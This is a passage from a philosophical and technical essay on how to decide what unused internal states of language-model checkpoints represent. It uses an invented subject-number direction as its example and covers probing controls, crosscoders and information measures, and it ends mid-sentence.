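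They can also disagree about whether the information is present before the system uses it. The argument from unexploited content needs cases in which it is. If structure and use usually develop together, as Shea thinks they sometimes do, such cases may be uncommon. Researchers can settle the order for a particular state by running experiments during learning, without having to define "content".

Finally, the parties disagree about what content is supposed to explain. They can all explain the walker's learning by the coincidence of the marks with the springs. To show that the marks also had content at the time, and that this content is more than another name for the coincidence, Cummins and colleagues need it to explain something further. It could, for example, explain why a system learns to use one state sooner than another when both carry the same information in equally readable formats.

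## Deciding what an unused state is about

An unused state correlates with many properties, so even if it can have content, a researcher still has to work out which of them it is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists several things that might fix the content of a vector in a network: its relation to the inputs, its relation to the outputs, the training examples, and its relations to other vectors. An unused state doesn't yet affect the output, so its content has to depend mostly on the others.

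An invented example makes it easier to compare the options. Suppose that, at an early checkpoint of a language model, the activity along one direction in the hidden state is either high or low when the model reaches the subject of a sentence. Nothing in the model uses this activity to choose a verb. A researcher measures it for 1,000 subjects in ordinary text:

| Kind of subject | Example | How many | Share with high activity |
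|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, ends in "-s" | keys | 420 | 95% |
| Plural, other ending | children | 80 | 30% |
| Singular, ends in "-s" | bus | 60 | 70% |
| Singular, other ending | key | 440 | 5% |

The next verb agrees with the subject 98% of the time, and the exceptions are unrelated to the activity. High activity therefore tends to occur when the subject is plural, when the word ends in "-s", and when the next verb is plural.

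### The property it carries most information about

The simplest rule assigns the property about which the state carries the most information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains the appeal: if a classifier can nearly always tell from a system's activations alone whether a cat is present, then on an informational theory those activations probably represent the cat. For the invented direction, with *A* for its activity, the mutual information comes to

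*I(A, "-s")* ≈ 0.58 bits, *I(A, plural)* ≈ 0.41 bits, *I(A, next verb)* ≈ 0.38 bits.

The state is about the word's ending under this rule. Applying the rule requires only recordings, labels and a probe with suitable controls, so a researcher can use it on a state that affects nothing.

However, the figures depend on the sample. In a sample of words like "child", "children", "man" and "men", nothing ends in "-s", so the ending carries no information. The activity would still be high for 30% of the plurals and only 5% of the singulars, and the same rule would now assign plurality even though the network has not changed.

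A second difficulty is that the rule favours whatever is closest to the state in the chain of causes. The network computes the activity from the preceding text, so the exact text settles it completely:

*I(A, text) = H(A)* ≈ 1 bit.

No property of the text can carry more information about the state than the exact wording does, so an unrestricted search would lead researchers to conclude that the state is about the exact wording. They avoid this by considering only a short list of candidates, but then their answer depends heavily on which ones they list.

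The rule also makes misrepresentation rare, because it picks the property that the state already fits best. Replacing Dretske's strict indication with a looser correlation would allow for misrepresentation, but Buckner points out that content then becomes less definite. A state in a bird may indicate a housefly, a fly, prey, and a small dark moving speck, each to a different degree.

### The domain whose relations it mirrors

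A structural theory assigns content by comparing relations among states with relations among things. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, an early large language model trained only on text. The prompt paired words for shades of red with their numerical colour values. GPT-3 could then predict the values for blues, which suggests that its internal arrangement of colour words resembled that of the colours themselves.

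This approach works only for a vehicle with many parts, and the invented direction has only two values, high and low. Those values match the difference between singular and plural, between words with and without a final "-s", and between "is" and "are". Swapping high and low would make none of these matches worse.

A researcher can learn more from the direction by comparing the four kinds of subject. Kinds that share an ending differ by 25 percentage points in how often the activity is high, while kinds with different endings differ by 65 points on average. Kinds that share a grammatical number differ by 65 points, and kinds with different numbers differ by only 45, which is the opposite of what a direction for number should produce. The pattern therefore matches spelling better than grammar. But this comparison requires knowing which words produce which activity, so it again relies partly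 on correlation. It also cannot separate plural subjects from plural verbs, since the two almost always occur together.

A richer geometry fits fewer domains, but may still fit more than one. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that several networks of properties can stand in the same relations, and suggest combining structure with other conditions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the further problem that models with different architectures can have similar geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

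### What training has selected it for

On a teleosemantic account, what the state is about would depend on what it has done that explains why it is there. This account applies to a network only if training is a kind of selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that it is, because training stabilises the roles of internal states according to how they contribute to the model's success. *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (2015) defines a representation as a function selected to optimise an objective. But a 2026 conference abstract, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, questions whether network training is genuine learning, or at least the kind of learning that can give a state a representational function.

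Gradient descent certainly differs from natural selection. Natural selection needs a population of variants, some of which leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent keeps a single set of weights and adjusts each one. In its plain form, a weight *w* changes by

*Δw = −η ∂L/∂w*,

where *L* is the loss and *η* the learning rate. To a first approximation, this change lowers the loss by *η(∂L/∂w)*<sup>2</sup>. Each weight thus changes because of its effect on the loss, and it changes more when the effect is larger.

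Gradient descent seems close enough to selection for teleosemantics. The theory needs a state's past effects to explain its presence, and competition within a population is only one way for that to happen. One important difference is that natural selection responds to effects that actually occurred, whereas gradient descent responds to how a small change in a weight would have changed the loss. Over many steps, though, a weight tends to stay where it is because moving it would have raised the loss on the training examples.

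The larger problem is specific to unused states. Suppose the state is in the last hidden state, *h*. The direction in which gradient descent would push *h* to lower the loss on one example is

*−∂L/∂h = Σ*<sub>v</sub> *(y*<sub>v</sub> *− p*<sub>v</sub>*) w*<sub>v</sub>,

with the same symbols as in the formula for updating the readout. If every readout row is at right angles to the invented direction, this sum has no component along it. Training may still alter the layers that produce the activity, but it does so for other reasons. The readout rows, by contrast, adjust to the whole hidden state, so training can fit the readout to an unused state before it can fit the state to the readout.

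If the activity affects nothing, selection gives it no content. But selection can give it content if it already has some minor use, for example by slightly lowering the probability that the next token is the possessive "'s". That ending is common after "key" and "children" but rare after "keys", so the activity improves prediction because it tracks the final "-s". If training strengthened the direction for this reason, the activity's content is that the word ends in "-s".

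To establish such an explanation, a researcher needs the training history and preferably a second training run. The researcher could retrain the model from the same initial weights on text in which "'s" is equally common after every kind of noun. If the direction no longer forms, training probably selected it for the possessive.

Even a complete history may leave several candidates for what a state represents, because learning responds to how well the state correlates with success. When two properties nearly always occur together, both can explain the success. Also, if content depends on history, a network whose weights came about by chance would at first represent nothing, even if those weights were identical to a trained model's. Philosophers discuss the same problem using Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person that has no past. Landau and Keren report Shea's view that Swampman would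 have no settled content at first but could acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback.

### What later learning or deployment would make of it

Buckner's forward-looking theory identifies a state's content without appealing to the past. The content is the property that error-correcting learning would most probably bring the state to indicate better in its environment, if learning revised the state at all. Buckner gives the example of a three-year-old who knows domestic cats well and calls the first tiger she sees a big kitty. The child has never been able to tell cats from tigers, so nothing in her past shows that her state excludes tigers. Buckner still counts calling the tiger a kitty as a mistake about cats, because the child will almost certainly learn to stop applying the state to tigers.

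In the kind of learning Buckner has in mind, the learner predicts what it will sense next, compares the prediction with what happens, and revises its states when they differ. Revisions that reduce the error tend to last, so a state moves towards some stable cluster of features in the environment. Once the state is close enough to one cluster that further revision will very probably take it there, it represents that cluster, even if learning is not complete.

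Although the theory explains content by error and defines error as a failure to match content, Buckner argues that it is not circular, because the learner detects the error without consulting the content. For example, someone who mistakes a decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and notices that they are missing. Each comparison uses only current predictions and current input, so the theory does not require the future to act on the present.

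Buckner's theory is meant for whole agents such as chimpanzees and ravens, but it carries over fairly naturally to a language model, which also learns by predicting its input. If the model began to use the invented direction, responding to "bus" as it does to "keys" would cause errors in predicting "are", "they" and "these". A direction that tracked grammatical number would help with all three. The invented direction's forward-looking content is therefore probably that the subject is plural. But errors can't correct the direction until the model starts using it, so this forecast depends on that happening first.

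A researcher could test the forecast by continuing training many times from the same checkpoint, with the text in a different order each time. If the direction comes to follow number in nearly every run, the assignment is well supported. If it follows number in half the runs and spelling in the rest, the state has no definite content of this kind. Buckner allows for such cases. The child's state might have been indeterminate between cats and tigers, and later learning might have split it in two.

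An experiment with ravens suggests another test. Buckner, Bugnyar and Reber trained ravens to watch through a peephole as someone hid food, and then to steal it. The ravens later guarded their own food when a peephole was open and they could hear but not see another raven. Buckner concludes that they represented *seeing* rather than another bird's line of gaze, because they extended the state to a cue that involved no gaze. One could likewise train the language model briefly on text with an invented plural ending, such as "keyzo" for "keys". If learning is moving the direction towards representing number, the direction should come to respond to the new ending.

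Buckner denies this kind of content to a frog that would keep snapping at pellets forever, since no learning would ever correct it. A saved checkpoint that nobody trains further is in the same position. The theory therefore has the awkward consequence that two identical copies of a network might differ in content because only one is about to resume training.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, another conference abstract from 2026, bases functions on people's purposes instead. In its terms, a system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it for something. A component has a function if it contributes to what the system is for, even if nobody knows the component exists. The abstract's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these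 plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it contributed to what the concrete was for.

*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives an older example of functions that come from users. When someone picks up a screwdriver to drive a particular screw, the screwdriver gets the function of driving that screw from the person's intention.

The practical case for deployment functions is that researchers who look inside a model usually want to predict or prevent failures in the tasks people use it for, which may differ from what it was trained to do. Like functions based on history, deployment functions allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. But a component has one only if it contributes to the system's purpose, and an unused state does not yet do so. The account applies to the invented direction only if we count what the direction will contribute in the finished model.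 Even then, what the direction is about depends on the product. In a program that completes sentences, it might be the next verb, while in one that teaches grammar it might be the subject's number.

### What its descendant is about

A researcher who has the later checkpoints can look up what the state became. If its descendant clearly represents plural subjects, perhaps the early state did too. But the researcher must first identify the descendant, which may lie along a quite different direction from the early state.

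The usual tool for breaking up hidden states is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Separate autoencoders for two checkpoints produce dictionaries that do not line up. A crosscoder fits one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Researchers run the same text through every checkpoint *c*, collect the hidden states *x*<sub>c</sub>, and compute

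*f = ReLU(Σ*<sub>c</sub> *E*<sub>c</sub>*x*<sub>c</sub> *+ b)* and *x̂*<sub>c</sub> *= D*<sub>c</sub>*f + b*<sub>c</sub>.

The encoders *E*<sub>c</sub> combine the hidden states from all checkpoints into a single list of feature activations, *f*. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder *D*<sub>c</sub>, which reconstructs that checkpoint's hidden state from *f*. Column *i* of *D*<sub>c</sub> gives the direction of feature *i* at that checkpoint, and the column's length shows how strongly the feature is present. Training penalises active features with long columns, so a feature's column shrinks at checkpoints where the feature is not needed.

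Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. To test the use of column length, they trained probes at each checkpoint to detect when a feature was active. Probe error tended to be smaller when the column was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. Most features that were not already present in the random initial weights began to form around step 1,000, and most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. A typical feature's direction after step 1,000 was almost at right angles to its direction before, so a descendant can keep its pattern of activation while its direction changes almost completely.

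*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) traces features with a series of autoencoders in which each feature keeps its index from one checkpoint to the next. It finds that some features shift from single tokens to broader concepts. Work by He and colleagues traces features by applying a shared dictionary to the weights of the readout instead of to activations.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, add a measure of use. At each checkpoint, they estimate how much removing a feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divide the size of each effect by the total across checkpoints, so a feature used only at the last of three checkpoints scores (0, 0, 1). A state that is unused at an early checkpoint but used later should have a decoder column of some length at the early checkpoint but almost no effect there.

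Their results bear directly on the invented direction. In Pythia-1B, they compared checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. The relative importance of a feature that detects the word-piece "-ans", as in "vans", was 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at the three checkpoints. For a feature that detects plural nouns denoting people, such as "students", it was 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. The model came to rely less on spelling and more on grammar, but these are separate features. The later one took over part of the early one's function as the early one became less important.

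A descendant and a successor are therefore easy to confuse. Ge and colleagues found a similar replacement in Pythia-160M on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Three features that mark the phrase between subject and verb were each in turn the largest contributor during training. If the invented direction faded and an unrelated direction later tracked number, we could infer nothing about the earlier state from the later content.

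### Where the answers differ

The assignments differ most clearly over the word "bus", for which the activity is usually high. Suppose that the sentence continues with "is", and that the direction's descendant tracks number:

| Basis for the content | What the direction is about | Is high activity for "bus" an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Most information | The word ends in "-s" | No |
| Matching structure | Undecided, though spelling fits best | Undecided |
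| Selection so far, no effects | Nothing | No |
| Selection so far, helps with "'s" | The word ends in "-s" | No |
| Likely correction | The subject is plural | Yes |
| Deployment to complete sentences | The next verb is plural, once the direction contributes | Yes, once it contributes |
| Descendant | The subject is plural | Yes |

The verdicts reverse for "children", for which activity is usually low. Low activity is correct if the direction is about spelling but wrong if it is about number. The candidates involving number and verbs lead to different verdicts only in rare cases, such as the British "the team are", where a singular noun takes a plural verb.

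Some of these answers are compatible because they address different questions. A researcher who wants to know what a probe could recover at this checkpoint needs the information measure and a description of the sample. Saying that the network has made a mistake requires a standard that doesn't come from the best-fitting correlation. Selection often provides no such standard for an unused state, so the remaining accounts depend on something outside the checkpoint, such as its likely future or its users' plans.

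### Hindsight and prospective function

Researchers who use the descendant's content to interpret an early state can easily read into it what they already know about the later state. A crosscoder increases this risk because it computes each feature's activation from all the checkpoints together, including the last.

Suppose that the direction's descendant is active for exactly the plural subjects. A crosscoder with one feature for plurals, ignoring the penalty on long columns, would best reconstruct the early activity with a column whose length is the difference between the two averages:

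423/500 − 64/500 ≈ 0.72.

At the last checkpoint the length would be 1, so the plural feature would look 72% formed early on, even though the activity at that point depends mostly on spelling. If the dictionary also contained a feature for words ending in "-s", the best fit to the early activity would give 0.65 to that feature and only 0.25 to the plural feature.

Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders are unlikely to merge unrelated features, because the features' conflicting activations would spoil the reconstruction. This is reasonable for features with little in common, but in the example, spelling and number coincide for 86% of the subjects. Merging them therefore adds little reconstruction error, and the penalty on active features may even favour it.

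Researchers' labels for features raise the same concern. Bayazit and colleagues warn that their annotations are partly subjective, that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret, and that it is easy to read humanlike concepts into features. One safeguard is to label a feature by what happens when researchers remove it. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changed between historical periods, does this on held-out examples instead of relying on the texts that activate the feature most. Removing an early state that has no effects will reveal nothing, so its label has to come from the early activations alone. A researcher could commit to the label before looking at later checkpoints and then test whether it predicts what the state's descendant does.

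Someone might reply that looking ahead is legitimate because a thing can have a function before it can perform it, as a chick's wings are for flying before the chick can fly. We might not realise this if we knew nothing about adult birds, but learning it from them would not be a mistake of hindsight.

The reply is right about wings, but wings get their function from earlier birds that flew. The nearest equivalent to that ancestry for a network is its training recipe. Developers reuse a recipe because earlier models trained with it performed well, and those models presumably passed through similar early states. A state that regularly appears before models produce correct agreement might therefore have the function of leading to it. Showing this requires evidence that the state recurs across runs and contributes to the outcome, since a recipe's success does not give a function to every state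 that occurs during training.

Buckner's version of the reply needs no earlier models, because it relies on what learning would probably do rather than on how a particular run turns out. If 20 runs continued from the same checkpoint, and the direction came to represent number in 19 of them and spelling in one, Buckner's version would assign the direction the same content at that checkpoint in all 20. The rule that uses the actual descendant would assign it a different content in the spelling run, even though the runs had not yet diverged.

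### Whether the state concerns the world or only text

"The subject is plural" can describe a word or the things it refers to. "Scissors" is grammatically plural but can refer to one object, and "furniture" is singular but usually refers to several. If the invented direction tracks grammar, activation along it should eventually be high for "scissors" and low for "furniture". If it tracks the number of objects, the pattern should be reversed.

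Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states could be about the world even if the model has received only text. People write about the world, so text carries information about it, and most of us can think about enriched uranium although we know of it only through others. The harder question is whether a model's states have the function of carrying such information. The immediate function of training is to predict the next token, which concerns text. They argue that predicting text can serve a further function that concerns the world.

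Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearer case is training after the initial stage, when developers reward a model for answers that people judge to be factually accurate. This selects states for tracking facts. They make a more limited claim about initial training. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so tracking the situation can be the more efficient way to predict text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed directions in its activations that encoded whose piece was on each square. When researchers edited the activations along those directions to change a piece, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that games have unusually strict rules, and they expect initial training to produce this kind of content only in limited domains.

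In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a more modest conclusion about one algorithm for turning words into vectors. Mallory takes the vectors to describe facts about the contexts in which words appear, and also to be what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe something and direct what to do about it. If the same analysis applied to the invented direction, "the subject is plural" and "the next verb is plural" might be the descriptive and directive sides of one content. The directive side would be missing until something used the direction.

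*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* asks whether training on data produced entirely by people may select states for tracking the world or only for tracking how people represent it. Decoding does not settle this. Researchers have recovered the locations of cities from language models' activations, but *World Properties without World Models* (2026) offers word associations as another explanation for results like this. A structural match between a model's states and the world faces the same difficulty, though *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that content about the world remains an empirical possibility for models trained only on text.

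The case for such content is weakest at early checkpoints. The Pythia models had no later training that rewarded factual accuracy, and Ge and colleagues found that they spent the earliest part of their training almost entirely on learning how often tokens occur and which tokens follow which. Verb agreement also favours the textual reading, because the model has to write "the scissors are" even when there is only one pair. A direction that training recruits only to choose verbs would therefore represent grammatical number. To represent how many objects there are, it would also have to be used where the number of objects mattered, such as in answering how many items are on a table.

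## Decoding information from a checkpoint, and the controls this needs

A researcher needs evidence that an unused state carries information before asking what the state is about, and this evidence usually comes from a probe. Showing that the information appeared at a particular point in training is harder than running a probe on one checkpoint, because a probe's accuracy depends on the dataset and the probe as well as the network.

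### From a property to a curve

To study subject number in Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues used a procedure that has five steps:

1. Choose a property and write prompts in which its values are equally common. They used 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", balanced between singular and plural subjects. A probe that ignores its input then scores 50%. If 80% of the subjects were singular, it could score 80% by always answering "singular".
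2. Run every prompt through every checkpoint and save the hidden states. They used 32 checkpoints and saved the last hidden state at the end of the prompt.
3. At each checkpoint, fit a probe to some of the saved states. Theirs was logistic regression, which looks for weights *w* and an offset *b* that make *p(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + e*<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>*)* high for plural subjects and low for singular ones.
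4. Test the probe on prompts with nouns that it has not seen. They kept all the prompts that shared a noun in the same group, and tested on each group after fitting on the others.
5. Plot the probe's accuracy against the training step, next to the model's own accuracy.

Separate test prompts are essential because a linear probe can fit its training labels even when they are unrelated to the network's states. In *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can separate *d* + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels. With 4,096 dimensions and 320 training prompts, a probe could therefore fit even random labels perfectly.

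The test prompts also have to use nouns that don't occur in the training prompts. Otherwise the probe can learn the label for each noun separately, such as plural for "keys", and score well without finding anything that plural subjects have in common. A stricter test also changes the sentence template, for example by fitting the probe on "The keys to the cabinet" and testing it on "The author that the senators admire".

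Small changes in the curve mean little, because an accuracy near 50% on 320 independent test prompts has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Prompts that share nouns are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The checkpoints also need to be close together early in training. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) studied versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. The first published checkpoint after the start of training came from step 20,000 of 2 million. Its hidden states already held nearly as much decodable information about many properties as those of the final checkpoint, so the researchers had to repeat the start of training to save 29 earlier checkpoints.

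### Why training cannot add information about the input

It is natural to describe a rising probe curve as the network gaining information, but this is wrong if "information" means mutual information. For a property *T* and a hidden state *R*, this is *I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R)*. Nobody can calculate the last term exactly for a large network, but a probe gives a bound. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the inequality

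*I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H*<sub>q</sub>*(T|R)*,

where *H*<sub>q</sub> is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that it gave to the right answer. A cross-entropy of 0.3 bits for subject number, for example, means that the hidden state carries at least 0.7 of the one bit.

As with the retina, later processing cannot add information about the input. This is a theorem, the data processing inequality. For any function *c*,

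*I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)*.

A function can lose the difference between two inputs by giving them the same output, but it cannot create a difference between identical inputs. A network computes its hidden states from the text, so they cannot carry more information about the subject's number than the text does.

Pimentel and colleagues go further and argue that hidden states usually carry exactly as much information as the input sentence. If every sentence produces a different vector, as is almost certain when the entries are real numbers, then a powerful enough decoder could recover the sentence from the vector. Their proof concerns BERT but does not depend on BERT's training. A network with random weights would normally also produce a different vector for each prompt. Its hidden states would then carry the full bit about subject number at step 0, and a plot of mutual information against training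 time would be flat.

On the loosest of Baker and colleagues' three levels, Pythia's hidden states therefore probably represented subject number before training began. Training changes how easy subject number is to extract from them.

A later layer can make a feature readable by a linear probe without adding any information about it. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, each either +1 or −1, and the subject is plural exactly when they match. Together the entries carry one bit about the subject's number. But no straight line separates (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) from (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and logistic regression can do no better on average than to give every prompt a probability of one half. If a later layer multiplies the two entries, the result is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, so a linear probe can read it.

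### Information that a particular reader could use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a measurement. They begin by specifying a family *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average surprise that any of its members can achieve:

*H*<sub>V</sub>*(Y|X) = min*<sub>f in V</sub> *E[−log*<sub>2</sub> *f(y|x)]*.

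The usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which seeing *X* improves the family's best predictions:

*I*<sub>V</sub>*(X → Y) = H*<sub>V</sub>*(Y|∅) − H*<sub>V</sub>*(Y|X)*,

where ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing. If *V* contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear classifiers, the two-entry state has 0 bits of usable information about number before the multiplication and 1 bit after it.

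V-information differs from mutual information in two relevant ways. First, it can increase through processing, as when someone decrypts a message. Xu and colleagues say this violates the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation because processing only makes existing information more usable. They disagree only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information. Second, V-information is asymmetric, because *Y* may be easy to predict from *X* when *X* is hard to predict from *Y*.

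The result always depends on the probe family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a strongly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. The claim that number "became decodable" at step 512 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies "by a linear probe".

### How much effort the probe needs

Two checkpoints can give the same accuracy even though the probe needs ten examples at one and ten thousand at the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count this effort. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender has to transmit all *n* labels in as few bits as possible. If both people already had the trained probe, this would cost

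*−Σ*<sub>i</sub> *log*<sub>2</sub> *p(y*<sub>i</sub>*|x*<sub>i</sub>*)* bits.

But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the full description length has to include the cost of conveying it.

In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in portions that end at positions *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>, …, *t*<sub>S</sub> = *n*. With *K* possible labels, each label in the first portion costs log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits. After each portion, both people train the same probe on everything sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next portion. The total is

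*L*<sub>online</sub> *= t*<sub>1</sub> *log*<sub>2</sub> *K − Σ*<sub>i=1…S−1</sub> *log*<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>θi</sub>*(next portion of labels | its hidden states)*,

where *θ*<sub>i</sub> are the probe's weights after portion *i*. If a few examples are enough to reveal the rule, all later portions are cheap.

The variational version charges for the probe directly:

*L*<sub>var</sub> *= KL(β‖α) − E*<sub>θ∼β</sub> *Σ*<sub>i</sub> *log*<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>θ</sub>*(y*<sub>i</sub>*|x*<sub>i</sub>*)*.

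Here *α* is a distribution over possible weights that both people agreed on beforehand, and *β* is the distribution after fitting. The KL term measures how far *β* has moved from *α*, so a complicated probe takes more bits to encode.

Voita and Titov tested both versions on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and on a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above them. Probes for part of speech were 97.8% accurate on ELMo's first layer above the word vectors and 95.7% on the corresponding random layer. The online description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, so encoding the labels took about 53% more bits with the random layer. A comparison between a checkpoint and step 0 could likewise show little change in accuracy but a large change in description length.

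Description lengths grow with the number of labels, so a single length means little without a baseline. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues divided the length at each checkpoint by the length at step 0, for nine tasks and 290 checkpoints from five random starting points. Probe performance improved most between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training.

### Control tasks and selectivity

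A probe can also succeed by recognising individual words and memorising a label for each. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this ability. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used it wherever the word appeared. "Keys" might count as an adverb in every sentence. No rule of English connects words to these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is then

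*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more complex probe was only 0.1 points better on the real task but much better at memorising the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

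Selectivity can reveal changes that accuracy misses. A linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input was 96.3% accurate, and one on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. Words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on something else, presumably grammatical category.

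Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a measure that penalises it may favour worse probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags and would have looked unselective, although its other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must be due to the probe alone, since a hidden state that makes a word's identity easy to read also contributes to that success.

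This control makes sense only when test words also occur in the training set. He and colleagues tested their probes on nouns held out of training, which already prevents memorisation. A probe cannot predict the random label of a noun it has never seen, so control accuracy would be 50% by construction and selectivity would add nothing to the ordinary score.

Testing a probe on new nouns does not prevent every shortcut. A probe that detects a final "-s" will do well on plurals it has never encountered. An experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests a control for this. Its probes predicted whether a patch, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, would succeed. Patches with states from early in the model's written reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position.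 One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control. For subject number, one could similarly shuffle the labels among nouns with the same ending. A probe that did no better than this control would probably be detecting the spelling.

### Controls for a claim about training

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard baseline for probes. A claim that something changed during training needs further controls:

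| Control | What the researcher does | False conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Fits the same probe at step 0 | Training made the property decodable |
| Raw input alone | Fits a probe to the words of the prompt | The network had to work the property out |
| Shuffled labels | Refits the probe after mixing up the labels | The score is better than chance |
| Random features | Replaces the hidden states with random vectors | The score depends on what the network computed |
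| Fixed probe family | Uses the same kind of probe, settings and data at every checkpoint | The hidden states became easier to read, when only the probe improved |

Untrained networks often do well on probes because random layers still pass on much of what is in their input. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, for example, gave 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech. Someone who probed only the trained model might have credited training with nearly all of that accuracy.

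The network has little to work out for some properties. Most words, for example, have the same part of speech wherever they occur, so knowing the word is usually enough to predict it. Pimentel and colleagues tried to predict parts of speech in eleven languages using BERT and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Their estimates favoured BERT in only five of the languages.

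Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can score by chance. With shuffled labels, the probes in He et al. stayed below 56%. A much higher score would suggest a mistake in the procedure, such as the same prompt appearing in both the training and the test data.

Random features come in two forms that test different things. He and colleagues used random numbers unrelated to the prompts, to check whether the classifier could fit such inputs. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave each word a fixed random vector. These vectors identify words perfectly and contain nothing else, so they show how well a probe can score by memorisation alone. That score can be high if the training set contains the test words.

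Even with fixed settings, a probe can become less constrained over training, because hidden states may grow and the usual penalty on large weights restricts a probe less when its inputs are larger. The probe's accuracy could then rise merely because the hidden states grew. Rescaling them to the same average size at every checkpoint removes this effect.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. This follows if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But mutual information hardly changes during training, so a perfect probe would produce a nearly flat curve. Studying development requires a probe limited enough that it can fail to decode the information at some checkpoints.

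A linear probe can miss information that is present, though. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word in a sentence each word depends on. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, was 89.0% accurate, and a probe with a hidden layer was 92.3% accurate. Some of the syntactic information may therefore have been in a form that the bilinear probe could not decode, although the probe with a hidden layer was also better at memorising.

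When labelling parts of speech, the complex probe often marked singular proper names ending in "-s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name, which the linear probe was less able to do. If so, the label reflected a combination that the probe made but ELMo may never have made. Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, arguing that better probes make fewer errors overall.

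The best guide to choosing a probe is what comes next in the network. A linear probe suits Pythia's last hidden state, which goes straight to the linear readout. In a middle layer, some of the next components are nonlinear, so a linear probe may underestimate the information they could use. There it helps to plot the results of both linear and nonlinear probes across checkpoints. If the nonlinear probe fails at step 0 but succeeds at step 1,000, and the linear probe succeeds only at step 5,000, the information was probably changing format between steps 1,000 and 5,000.

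### Refitting a probe or carrying it forward

He et al. fitted a new probe at every checkpoint. Their curve shows when a linear readout could extract the property, even if the direction it would need changes between checkpoints. A researcher can instead fit one probe at an early checkpoint, freeze it, and apply it to later ones to test whether a readout with a fixed direction would continue to work.

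These methods can give very different results. Suppose singular and plural states form two round clouds of equal spread *σ*, with their centres a distance *d* apart. A newly fitted probe looks along the line between the centres, and its accuracy is *Φ(d/2σ)*, where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If that line has turned by an angle *θ* since someone froze the old probe, the old probe's accuracy is

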